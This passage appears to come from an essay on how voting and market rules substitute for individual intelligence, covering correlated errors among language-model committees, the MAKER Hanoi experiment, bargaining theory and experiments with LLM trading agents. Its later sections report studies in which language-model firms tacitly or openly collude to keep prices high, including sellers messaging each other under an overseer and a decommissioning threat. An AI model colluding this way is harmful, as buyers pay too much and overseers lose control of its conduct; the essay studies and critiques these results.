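|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

This is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. With 101 members, majority voting raises the chance of a correct decision by 38 percentage points over that of a single member, although no member has become more competent. The committee is also right more often than an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time, so in this case a voting rule substitutes for individual intelligence.

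The last column shows why majority voting does not guarantee a minimum level of accuracy. When members are right less than half the time, voting makes the group less accurate than any of them. Like avoiding losses in an auction, being slightly better than a coin toss requires a small amount of intelligence that the rule cannot supply.

### When voters share their mistakes

The theorem also requires independent errors. Suppose that three questions in ten contain a misleading clue that fools everyone, and that members answer the others correctly six times out of seven. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But a majority vote among 11 members is now right only about 70 per cent of the time, and a vote among a million does no better, because adding voters doesn't help with the misleading questions.

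Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a more general model. Each member's judgement depends on a score with two random parts, W, which all members share, and ε, which is private to each:

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

Both parts follow a standard normal distribution, and a member is right if the score falls below a cutoff that gives an accuracy of p. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two members' scores. As the committee grows, the private parts average out but W remains. If p is above one half, the majority's probability of being wrong approaches

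Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit. The best that a majority can do, however many members it has, is therefore:

| Correlation ρ | Members right 60% of the time | Members right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 99.6% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 94% |
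| 0.6 | 63% | 86% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in competition mathematics, gives a simpler rule of thumb. If errors have an average correlation of r, N votes are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than 3.3. The study tried to remedy this by prompting each voter to use a different method, such as starting with small cases or working backwards from the answer, but the different prompts did not help.

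### How often language models make the same mistake

A committee of different language models might seem to offer independent opinions, since different companies train them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option:

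| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option would attract independent voters too. But a shared mistake does a committee the same damage whatever causes it. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing weak models with better ones may therefore improve each vote while making the votes less independent.

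Li and Hai measured correlation, as they define it, using 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models checked factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The average correlation between open models from different families was about 0.6. With correlations in the range Li and Hai measured, a committee whose members were each right 80 per cent of the time would still make between 21 and 90 per cent as many errors as a single model, however many members it had.

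Other studies compare voting with the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) used 17 models that answer questions about images. Five belonged to one family and sometimes outvoted the best model's correct answer by making the same mistake. *SLMJury* (2026) used small models to judge whether answers were correct and tried all ten panels of three drawn from its five best judges.

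| Study | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| *Hidden Clones* | 86.3% | 86.7% | 95.1% |
| *SLMJury*, best panel | 89.55% | 89.61% | – |

Voting added almost nothing in two of these studies and made results worse in the third. However, these studies compared the vote with the best single model, which is a harder test than Condorcet's comparison with the group's typical member. The researchers knew which model was best because they had the correct answers. An organisation that can't test its models this way may still be safer taking a vote than choosing a model at random.

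The legal study concludes from its last figure that the models collectively know the answer but that no voting rule recovers it. The figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be correct 98.7 per cent of the time.

Shared errors also weaken other organisational safeguards. One is to have a second model check the first. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Another safeguard is the chance to try elsewhere after a rejection, as job applicants do. In a simulation with real résumés, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm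 instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but repeated attempts help much less when the same kind of judgement decides each one. Gode and Sunder's traders, by contrast, drew a new price every time.

### How many approvals to require

A majority is only one possible rule. A bank could instead approve a loan if any one of its reviewers supports it, or only if all of them do. Suppose each of three independent reviewers approves 80 per cent of good loans and 25 per cent of bad ones:

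| Approvals required | Good loans accepted | Bad loans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99% | 58% |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 16% |
| 3 of 3 | 51% | 2% |

The best rule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If half the applications are good and both mistakes cost the same, the bank should require two approvals. If accepting a bad loan costs four times as much as rejecting a good one, it should require all three. The choice of rule matters less as the reviewers agree more often. If they always agree, the bank accepts 80 per cent of good loans and 25 per cent of bad ones under every rule, just as it would with a single reviewer.

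Li and Hai used real models to test how much the choice of voting rule affects a committee's losses. They estimated each model's accuracy and correlations on half the test items, then chose the number of required approvals for committees of three to nine and measured the losses on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Accounting for the severity of mistakes lowered it to 52.50, and accounting for correlations as well lowered it to 50.77. The models and their votes stayed the same, so the whole 16 per cent reduction came from the rule. Most of it came from accounting for the severity of mistakes, which a simple majority ignores.

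### A million steps without an error

Voting can achieve much more when an organisation also divides the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^D − 1 moves with D disks, or 1,048,575 with 20.

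The reasoning models that Apple researchers tested in 2025 failed beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the million-step experiment. Small error rates are enough to cause such failures. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 moves without an error, and practically no chance of completing a million.

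Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER, which works as follows:

1. Each call to the language model handles a single move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. A program passes these on to the next call.
2. For every move, the program collects answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes.
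3. The program discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format and asks again, because such answers are often signs of confusion.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers to a given move are the same, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run:

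| Required lead, k | 1 error in 1,000 answers | 1 error in 100 | 1 error in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | 0% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 99% | 0% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 98% |

Requiring a larger lead can make up for a weaker model, but it takes more answers. A move needs about k/(2p − 1) answers on average, where k is the required lead and p is the probability that an answer is correct. That is about three answers for a model with one error in 1,000 and a required lead of three, and ten for a model with one error in ten and a required lead of eight. The weaker model would therefore be cheaper if each of its answers cost less than about 30 per cent as much as one from the stronger model.

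The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move. Dividing the work into single moves affects the cost far more. If each call had to produce a sequence of moves, two calls would rarely produce the same correct sequence. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, using a model that gets one move in 100 wrong would cost about 23,000 times as much if each call handled 1,000 moves instead of one.

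The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Larger reasoning models made about as many errors per move, and the researchers estimated that the small model would save thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. When a move needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

This success is surprising given Li and Hai's results. When they asked the same model a question several times, its errors had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three answers was hardly better than one. Yet when Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. The results probably differ because the two tasks produce different kinds of error. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it, whereas a model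 following a simple instruction makes occasional slips that vary from one attempt to the next.

Even so, the errors were not fully independent. Before the program discarded long and badly formatted answers, far more moves had two wrong answers in a row than chance would predict. One move took 18 votes to settle. In both of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce for it, the model treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one. The correct answer won because it was still more likely than either wrong one. If a wrong answer had been the most likely at even one of the million moves, extra votes would have made failure more likely, as they do for a committee whose members are right 40 per cent of the time.

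### Who made the plan

The most serious objection to this experiment is that people did the hard part. Meyerson and colleagues decided what would count as a step and put the strategy in every prompt, so some of the intelligence came from them, as it does from the designer of an auction. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. A short computer program could follow that strategy without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say the puzzle tests whether models can carry out a plan reliably, as distinct from having the insight to find one.

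The objection accounts for at most part of the result. Meyerson and colleagues report that models usually propose this strategy themselves when nobody supplies one. They also cite earlier work in which models failed at long tasks even with a correct plan. The plan alone was therefore not enough, and the division of work and the voting made a difference.

We could also doubt whether MAKER is an organisation at all. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose crediting a group of agents only with what it achieves beyond the best single agent on the same computing budget. The test is sensible, but its result for MAKER depends on what counts as a single agent. Every call in MAKER goes to the same model with the same instructions, and the calls exchange only moves and positions. We could describe MAKER as an organisation with a million small jobs, or as one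 model inside a carefully designed program. The experiment supports the claim about rules under either description, because the structure around an unreliable model made the whole process reliable.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the agents divide the task themselves. Some agents split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and proposed a way to combine the results, while others voted on the proposals or solved the smallest parts. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. This only partly answers the objection, because people still designed the roles and the procedure for splitting problems, and schools already teach a method for multiplication.

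MAKER's method suits tasks in which a short record of the current situation contains everything needed for the next step. The right answer at each step must also be more likely than any wrong one, and a program must be able to tell when two answers match. Calculating a payroll from fixed rules probably meets these conditions, but finding out why an aeroplane crashed does not, because each discovery changes what the investigators should look for next, so nobody can list the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems are of this second kind.

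## What happens when the agents are strategic

The fifth premise is that rules that work with simple traders also work with capable ones. Gode and Sunder's programs offered prices they drew at random. A capable trader can work out which offer pays best, and that offer is often dishonest. The incentive to be dishonest is strongest in the smallest market, with one buyer and one seller.

### One buyer, one seller and one attempt

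Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each trader knows only their own number. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller writes down an ask at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between. Otherwise they don't trade.

If both are honest, they trade whenever v is above c. The gain d = v − c has a density of 1 − d between 0 and 1, so the average gain is

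∫ d(1 − d) dd, from 0 to 1, = 1/6

But traders can earn more by being dishonest. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller asks exactly his cost. Bidding 0.9 earns the buyer 0.2025 on average. Bidding 0.6 earns her 0.27, a third more, because the better prices outweigh the lost trades. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than his cost.

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, worked out what happens when both traders reason like this. They found an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither trader can improve on alone:

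bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

ask = (2/3)c + 1/4

To check the buyer's half, note that the seller's asks are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12, with a density of 3/2. If she raises her bid b by a tiny amount δ, she gains extra trades with probability (3/2)δ, each worth v − b to her. She also pays δ/2 more in the trades she would have made anyway, which have probability (3/2)(b − 1/4). At the best bid these two effects cancel out:

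v − b = (b − 1/4)/2

Solving for b gives her formula, and the seller's follows in the same way.

The bid then reaches the ask only if (2/3)(v − c) is at least 1/6, so they trade only when the value exceeds the cost by 1/4 or more. The average gain is the same integral as before, but starting from 1/4:

1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64

This is 84 per cent of what the traders would gain in total if they were honest. They miss 44 per cent of worthwhile trades, but only those with the smallest gains.

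Random traders who never offer at a loss would realise only 23 per cent of the possible gains in a single attempt, so strategy helps a great deal here. But if random traders can keep drawing new prices, they overtake the strategic traders' 84 per cent by about the twelfth attempt and approach 100 per cent with further attempts.

### A loss that no rule can remove

Strategic traders might also do better under different rules, perhaps with more rounds or a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that they can never do perfectly. The theorem assumes that value and cost are private and independent, and that each can fall anywhere in a range, with the two ranges overlapping. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

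- The two trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, and only then.
- Each follows the strategy that serves them best, given what they know.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else puts in money.

The uniform example shows why. In a fully efficient procedure, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. She could imitate a buyer with a slightly lower value and keep the difference each time she traded. To stop her, the procedure must raise her expected profit at rate v as her value rises. Starting from zero, her profit reaches v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible values. The seller needs another 1/6 for the same reason. Together they need an expected profit of 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average.

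Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that in the uniform case no procedure does better than 9/64. Splitting the difference is therefore the best rule available if the traders settle on the linear equilibrium, but they may not. If the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, neither can gain by changing alone, and they never trade.

So strategic traders can do worse than random ones here. With enough attempts, random traders get nearly all the gains, while strategic traders get at most 84 per cent whatever the rules. The theorem doesn't apply to random traders because they don't respond to incentives.

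### Why numbers help

The usual reply is that real markets have more than two traders. In *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) studied a sealed-bid double auction with m buyers and m sellers, in which all trades take place at one price. They proved that, in equilibrium, traders misstate their values by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the share of the possible gains from trade that they lose shrinks at least as fast as 1/m².

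A low bid helps a buyer only if it sets the price, which becomes less likely as the market grows. She still risks missing a good trade, so she bids closer to what the item is worth to her. Traders then miss fewer good trades, and the ones they miss are worth less, so the total loss falls with the square of the number of traders on each side. If the loss started at 16 per cent with one trader on each side and followed this pattern exactly, a market with six on each side would lose less than half a per cent. Gode and Sunder's students may therefore have had little to gain from bidding strategically in a market of twelve.

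This is a strong defence of the fifth premise, but it assumes that traders act alone and that they find the equilibrium. Neither is guaranteed in a continuous auction, where traders also choose when to make an offer.

### The program that waited

In 1990 the Santa Fe Institute held a tournament for programs that trade in a double auction, which Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994) describe in *Characterizing Effective Trading Strategies*. The winner, written by the economist Todd Kaplan, let other traders negotiate until the best bid and the best ask were close together, then took the deal. According to Chen and Tai's *A Comparison of Effective Trading Agents in Double Auction Markets*, Kaplan's program was one of 30 entries and neither adapted to the market nor tried to predict it.

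Such a program relies on the information in other traders' offers. Rust and colleagues found that markets made up of these programs fared badly, because when every trader waits, there are no offers to accept. A strategy can therefore be the best choice for each trader and still ruin the market once enough of them adopt it. Random traders don't have this problem, because they keep making offers whether or not it is wise.

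Chen and Tai later ran their own contest with 11 strategies from the literature, including Kaplan's, in markets of four buyers and four sellers. A belief-learning program, which estimates the chance that each offer will succeed, earned the most. They then added traders that evolved their own rules by genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines the more successful rules. Against honest opponents, these traders averaged between 110 and 126 per cent of the profit they would have made at the equilibrium price, but they needed hundreds of trading days or more to learn to trade well.

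### How much a learner gains from random traders

Wright and Wellman (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, asked the narrower question of how much one clever trader can gain if everyone else trades at random. Their simulated market had 16 traders and a market maker, who constantly offered both to buy and to sell. Each random trader drew a target profit from a fixed range. It accepted an existing offer if that gave it at least a set fraction of its target, and otherwise posted its own.

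They first looked for ranges that no random trader would want to swap for another. In one such equilibrium, every trader drew a target between 380 and 420 and would settle for half of it. They then had one trader use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation. After a million practice games, this trader averaged 468.1, compared with 461.8 for the random traders. It usually asked for a little less than they did, but asked for more when a good offer was available or recent prices were favourable.

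The learner beat the random traders in all 20 equilibria that Wright and Wellman tested, so random trading is never quite stable. But a gain of 1.4 per cent is small, and a badly chosen range cost a trader more than failing to adapt did. The random traders were also hardly mindless, because the search for an equilibrium had chosen their range for them and settling for half the target is a crude way of reacting to the market. When Wright and Wellman removed the option to settle, the learner's average gain rose from 4.7 to 10.9. They let only one trader learn at a time, so the experiment measures how much one trader gains by learning, not what happens when all of them learn.

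### Why a seller might not undercut

Traders can do more damage together than alone, as the three colluding sellers did in the six-trader example. Collusion is fragile because each seller would like to undercut the others, but it can survive if they expect undercutting to start a price war.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a market in which two firms sell similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit. They set prices at the same time, and a formula determines how much each one sells. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more by changing its price alone, is 1.47 and earns each firm 22.3 per period. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 from each.

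If both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.92, one of them could drop to about 1.66 and earn 41 for one period, a gain of about 7. If both then charged the competitive price for just one period, the firm that cut its price first would lose about 11 compared with staying at the monopoly price. A firm that cares about future profit and expects retaliation will therefore keep its price at 1.92, even if the two firms never communicate.

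High prices here mostly move money from buyers to sellers, but they also drive some buyers away. The demand formula gives an efficiency of 99 per cent at the competitive price and 85 per cent at the monopoly price. Buyers' gains fall by more than half between the two.

Programs using Q-learning can reach high prices in such markets without communicating. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 paper on collusion between language models, notes that the stability of those prices depends on timing and on what each program can observe. The programs also need long training, and Fish and colleagues wanted to know whether language models would reach high prices without it.

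### Language models as price-setters

A separate copy of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, ran each firm for 300 periods. Each copy received the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with its own earlier notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The copies were not told the demand formula, or that their rival was a program.

There were two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One reminded the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. They were higher with the reminder about profitability, which brought total profits close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues later tried other instructions and a newer model:

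| Last 50 periods | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, reminded about profitability | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

In theory, a firm that cares less about the future should be more willing to undercut its rivals. GPT-4 did not change its prices when told to prefer earlier profit, and it wrote about price wars more often.

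The wording of the instructions also mattered in an auction. Two copies of GPT-4 repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5 per cent of the item's value when the instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6 per cent when they stressed that higher bids win more often. Efficiency was 100 per cent either way, because it made no difference who got the item, so the bidders' extra profit came entirely from the seller.

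Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four firms in the same kind of market and gave them to the cheapest models of four companies, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Each market ran 20 times, and the results when all four firms used the same model were:

| Model | Average price | Share of the possible extra profit |
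|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% |

The extra profit is what the firms would gain by moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The rules were the same in every row, so the outcome depended heavily on the agents. Mixing the models did not reliably keep the extra profit low. Two Claude firms and two Gemini firms together captured 92 per cent of it, but a market with one firm of each kind captured 2 per cent.

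### Sellers who talk to each other

In those markets, a formula stands in for the buyers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used language models for both buyers and sellers. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers had a cost of $80 per lot. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could trade one lot, at a price halfway between the matched bid and ask. In the standard version, the sellers could message each other.

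Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions with messages and ten without. In other sessions, a notice from the chief executive threatened to decommission any seller that failed to keep its margins healthy, or an overseer read the messages and could restrict them to five characters. They report average prices and the sellers' total profits, from which we can estimate how many of the 150 possible trades took place:

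| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Rough share of possible trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 53% |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 29% |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 39% |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 15% |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 19% |

Sellers who could talk planned together more and asked for higher prices. Agrawal and colleagues treat any price above $90 as above the competitive level, but $90 is only the midpoint between the buyers' value and the sellers' cost. At any price from $80 to $100, all five buyers would be willing to buy and all five sellers to sell, so every price in the table is compatible with competitive equilibrium.

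The missing trades are much better evidence that something went wrong. Every trade creates a surplus of $20, so the last column also roughly measures efficiency, which is poor throughout. The sellers would have made $1,500 by trading every lot at $90, so if they were acting as a cartel, they did it very badly. The pressure condition is also hard to interpret, because the notice told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades. A seller could hold out for $96 simply because management seemed to want that.

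### Collusion or a failure to find the price

Struski and colleagues object to treating high prices as evidence of collusion. Doing so assumes that language models would reach the competitive price if they were not colluding, but the models in their own markets did not fully converge even though they had no channel for messages. They also doubt that sellers lowering their asks one cent at a time is a sign of collusion, since most of the improved offers in their markets were one-cent steps. Learning algorithms can also seem to collude when they have merely explored too few prices, according to earlier work cited by Lee.

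Fish and colleagues have two good replies. First, GPT-4 could search for a profitable price, since it came close to the best one within 100 periods whenever it ran a monopoly. Second, written concerns about price wars affected its prices. The researchers returned to particular points in finished runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Its prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by almost the same amount.

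But the retaliation looks too weak to support a cartel. Fish and colleagues estimate that when a rival cut its price by 1, GPT-4 with the reminder about profitability cut its own by about 0.10 in the next period. A drop from 1.92 to 1.66 would provoke a cut of less than 0.03. Even if the rival stayed at 1.66 permanently, the estimate implies a cut of only about 0.05, and undercutting would remain profitable. A large deliberate cut might provoke a stronger response than these averages from ordinary play suggest. But when Fish and colleagues gave two competing firms different sets of instructions, the firm told that lower prices sell more charged less and earned more than its rival.

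Lee's markets are also consistent with this. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 18 per cent of the time. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every firm stayed at 3.00, the price they had all happened to choose in the first period. This was so far above the monopoly price that each firm earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the models described it as a stable cooperative equilibrium. GPT's prices drifted upwards without settling, and GPT hardly ever mentioned cooperation in its notes.

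The same label therefore covers at least two kinds of behaviour. Some models keep prices profitably high to avoid a price war that would probably be mild. Others end up with high prices that also hurt the sellers. Buyers pay too much in both cases. A rival willing to undercut would solve the first problem more easily than a ban on messages between sellers, because most of these sellers had no way to send messages.

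### Which agents do worse than random traders

A market's performance with random traders is not a lower bound, because more capable traders can make the market perform worse under the same rules. This happens with the lone buyer and seller, and with the colluding sellers in the six-trader example.

Random traders score highly partly because the rules suit them. If the two firms in Fish and colleagues' market drew their prices at random between their cost and the ceiling of about 4.50 that the models were given, efficiency would be only about 50 per cent. Most of those prices are too high to attract buyers, and the firms could not try again within the period. Even a monopoly would be more efficient, at 85 per cent.

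The fifth premise is most likely to hold when traders know their values, act alone, face many competitors on both sides of the market and are willing to settle before it closes. In those conditions the 1993 students matched the random programs, and Wright and Wellman's learner found little to exploit. The premise is false when traders can move the price enough to profit from holding back, either because there are only two of them or because they act together. It also fails when all the traders wait for someone else to make an offer. They can do this without any agreement and, as Kaplan's program showed, with very little intelligence.

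## Language-model agents in markets and matching schemes

Language models already trade real goods on people's behalf. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when about seventy people let agents built on Anthropic's Claude bargain for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) simulates similar dealings between agents for customers and agents for businesses. But a count of deals does not show how many good ones the agents missed. To measure that, an experimenter has to assign each trader a value for the goods, as Smith did in 1962.

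*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that if good rules can make nearly random traders efficient, rules should matter even more when the traders are software with opaque strategies. That may be true, but it does not follow that the existing rules are the right ones. Random traders did well because they kept naming new prices until they named an acceptable one, but a language model can remember earlier offers, plan ahead and hold out for a better deal.

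### Smith's first market again

In 2024, Jia and Yuan used language models to repeat Smith's experiment and reported that the market did not converge to equilibrium. Their exchange only recorded prices and matched any bid and ask that crossed. Struski and colleagues used newer models, averaged over repeated runs and enforced the rule that a new offer must beat the standing one.

Their market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers with the 1962 card values, so the equilibrium was again six trades at $2.00. It ran for five rounds of up to 300 turns each. Each turn, the software randomly picked a trader who had not yet traded that round and asked it for an offer. Each trader knew its own value or cost, the standing bid and ask, and the history of all offers. The instructions forbade trading at a loss, though the exchange would have allowed it. All 22 traders in a run were copies of the same model, and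 three models were tested in ten runs each.

| Traders | Efficiency, average of five rounds | Efficiency, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Price dispersion, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87% | 91% | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 72% | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 67% | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6 |
| Smith's subjects | – | – | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5 |

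Dispersion is the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily. Its dispersion fell from 27.6 per cent in the first round to 11.7 per cent in the last. Gemini's efficiency dropped from 83 per cent in the first round to 58 per cent in the fourth, and GPT-5.4's fluctuated between 36 and 67 per cent.

Struski and colleagues conclude that these markets were less efficient than markets of people, but they give no efficiency figure for Smith's subjects. The card values imply that his subjects reached at most 93 per cent in their fourth round, compared with an average of 89 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini in the same round. The small model may therefore have come close to people on efficiency, although its prices were more than three times as scattered as theirs at the end. The human figures come from a single group of students.

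### A cent at a time

Suppose the standing bid is $1.50 and the standing ask is $2.50. A buyer who values the good at $3.00 could accept the ask and earn 50 cents. Or she could bid $1.51, which would put her ahead of the other buyers and earn her $1.49 if a seller accepted. Most of the improved offers in these markets were one-cent steps like this.

Each one-cent step makes sense for the trader who takes it. But if nobody concedes more than that, a $1 gap takes 100 offers to close. If a similar gap opens after every trade, 300 turns allow about three trades. GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap had almost disappeared, and it averaged 3.0 trades a round.

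GPT-5.4's efficiency was lower than the number of trades alone would suggest. The best three trades in this market would realise 80 per cent of the surplus, but GPT-5.4 averaged 53 per cent. If the price is near $2.00 and chance decides which intramarginal traders trade, three trades realise 50 per cent on average. A race in cents may therefore lack random bidding's tendency to put the most valuable trades first. The averages could also arise if some runs completed nearly all their trades while others stalled.

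The other two models accepted offers sooner. Gemini did so when the gap was about 50 cents on average. GPT-5.4 mini's buyers did so at about 25 cents, while its sellers mostly waited. Nearly 40 per cent of GPT-5.4 mini's improved bids were jumps of more than 25 cents, whereas over 90 per cent of its improved asks were one-cent steps. It seems that trading can continue as long as one side concedes readily.

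This explanation fits Gemini less well. Accepting offers across a wide gap would scatter its prices, but it should also have produced many trades, and Gemini made fewer trades after the first round.

GPT-5.4 also did not bargain hard consistently. Once one side had opened the market, traders on the other side almost always made their first offer at exactly their own value or cost, which left them no profit. Haggling over a cent after such an offer seems more habitual than strategic.

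Some of the stubbornness may come from the instructions, which were to buy at the "lowest possible price" or sell at the highest. They included a cap on orders but not its size, and no guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of no trade. GPT-4's prices in the collusion experiments changed with the wording of its instructions, so adding a sentence about the profit lost by missing a trade might make a large difference.

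Struski and colleagues caution that the small model's success may not generalise, because they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size. They also note that a higher turn limit might have produced more trades, but argue that speed matters in its own right, because a market that is slow to become efficient is inefficient in the meantime. That is reasonable, but it means the efficiency figures depend partly on the turn limit they chose.

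Other language-model traders have also fallen short of full efficiency in a continuous double auction. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an efficiency of 71.5 per cent and an average of 2.42 trades per period, where three would have been efficient.

### Comparisons with random traders

Struski and colleagues did not run random traders in their market, so their results cannot show whether the models did better than chance. A rough calculation suggests that GPT-5.4 may have done worse. Suppose the standing ask is $2.00, nobody has traded yet, and a randomly chosen buyer bids a random amount between zero and her value. Averaged over the 11 buyers, the chance that the bid reaches the ask is about 12 per cent. Buyers get half the turns, so the first trade should take at most about 17 turns on average, whereas closing a $1 gap in one-cent steps takes 100 steps. Later trades would take longer,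 because the keenest traders leave first. A short simulation could settle the question.

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) did include random traders. Ten households with solar panels sold electricity to ten without. Sellers could always sell to the grid for 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and buyers could always buy from it for 20 cents. Each household named one price a day for 100 simulated days, and all of a day's trades took place at a single price.

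Throughout the 100 days, the households traded more when OpenAI's GPT-5 mini named the prices than when the prices were random. If the ten random bids and ten random asks are ranked together, the number of trades equals the number of bids in the top half, which is five on average. Random traders therefore realise 50 per cent of the possible gains if every household has the same amount to trade, as a lone buyer and seller do in one attempt.

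So the language model's intelligence was useful in a market that gave traders only one attempt a day, unlike the 1993 market. This is evidence for a trade-off between rules and intelligence, although the comparison used only one language model.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested a trial-and-error program that mostly repeats whichever price has earned it the most. After about 40 days, it traded about as much as GPT-5 mini. They then raised both grid prices by 7 cents in a market split equally among GPT-5 mini, trial-and-error and random traders. The trial-and-error program kept bidding its old prices and did worse than the random traders, which drew their prices from the new range. GPT-5 mini, which received the new grid prices in its instructions, did about as well as before.

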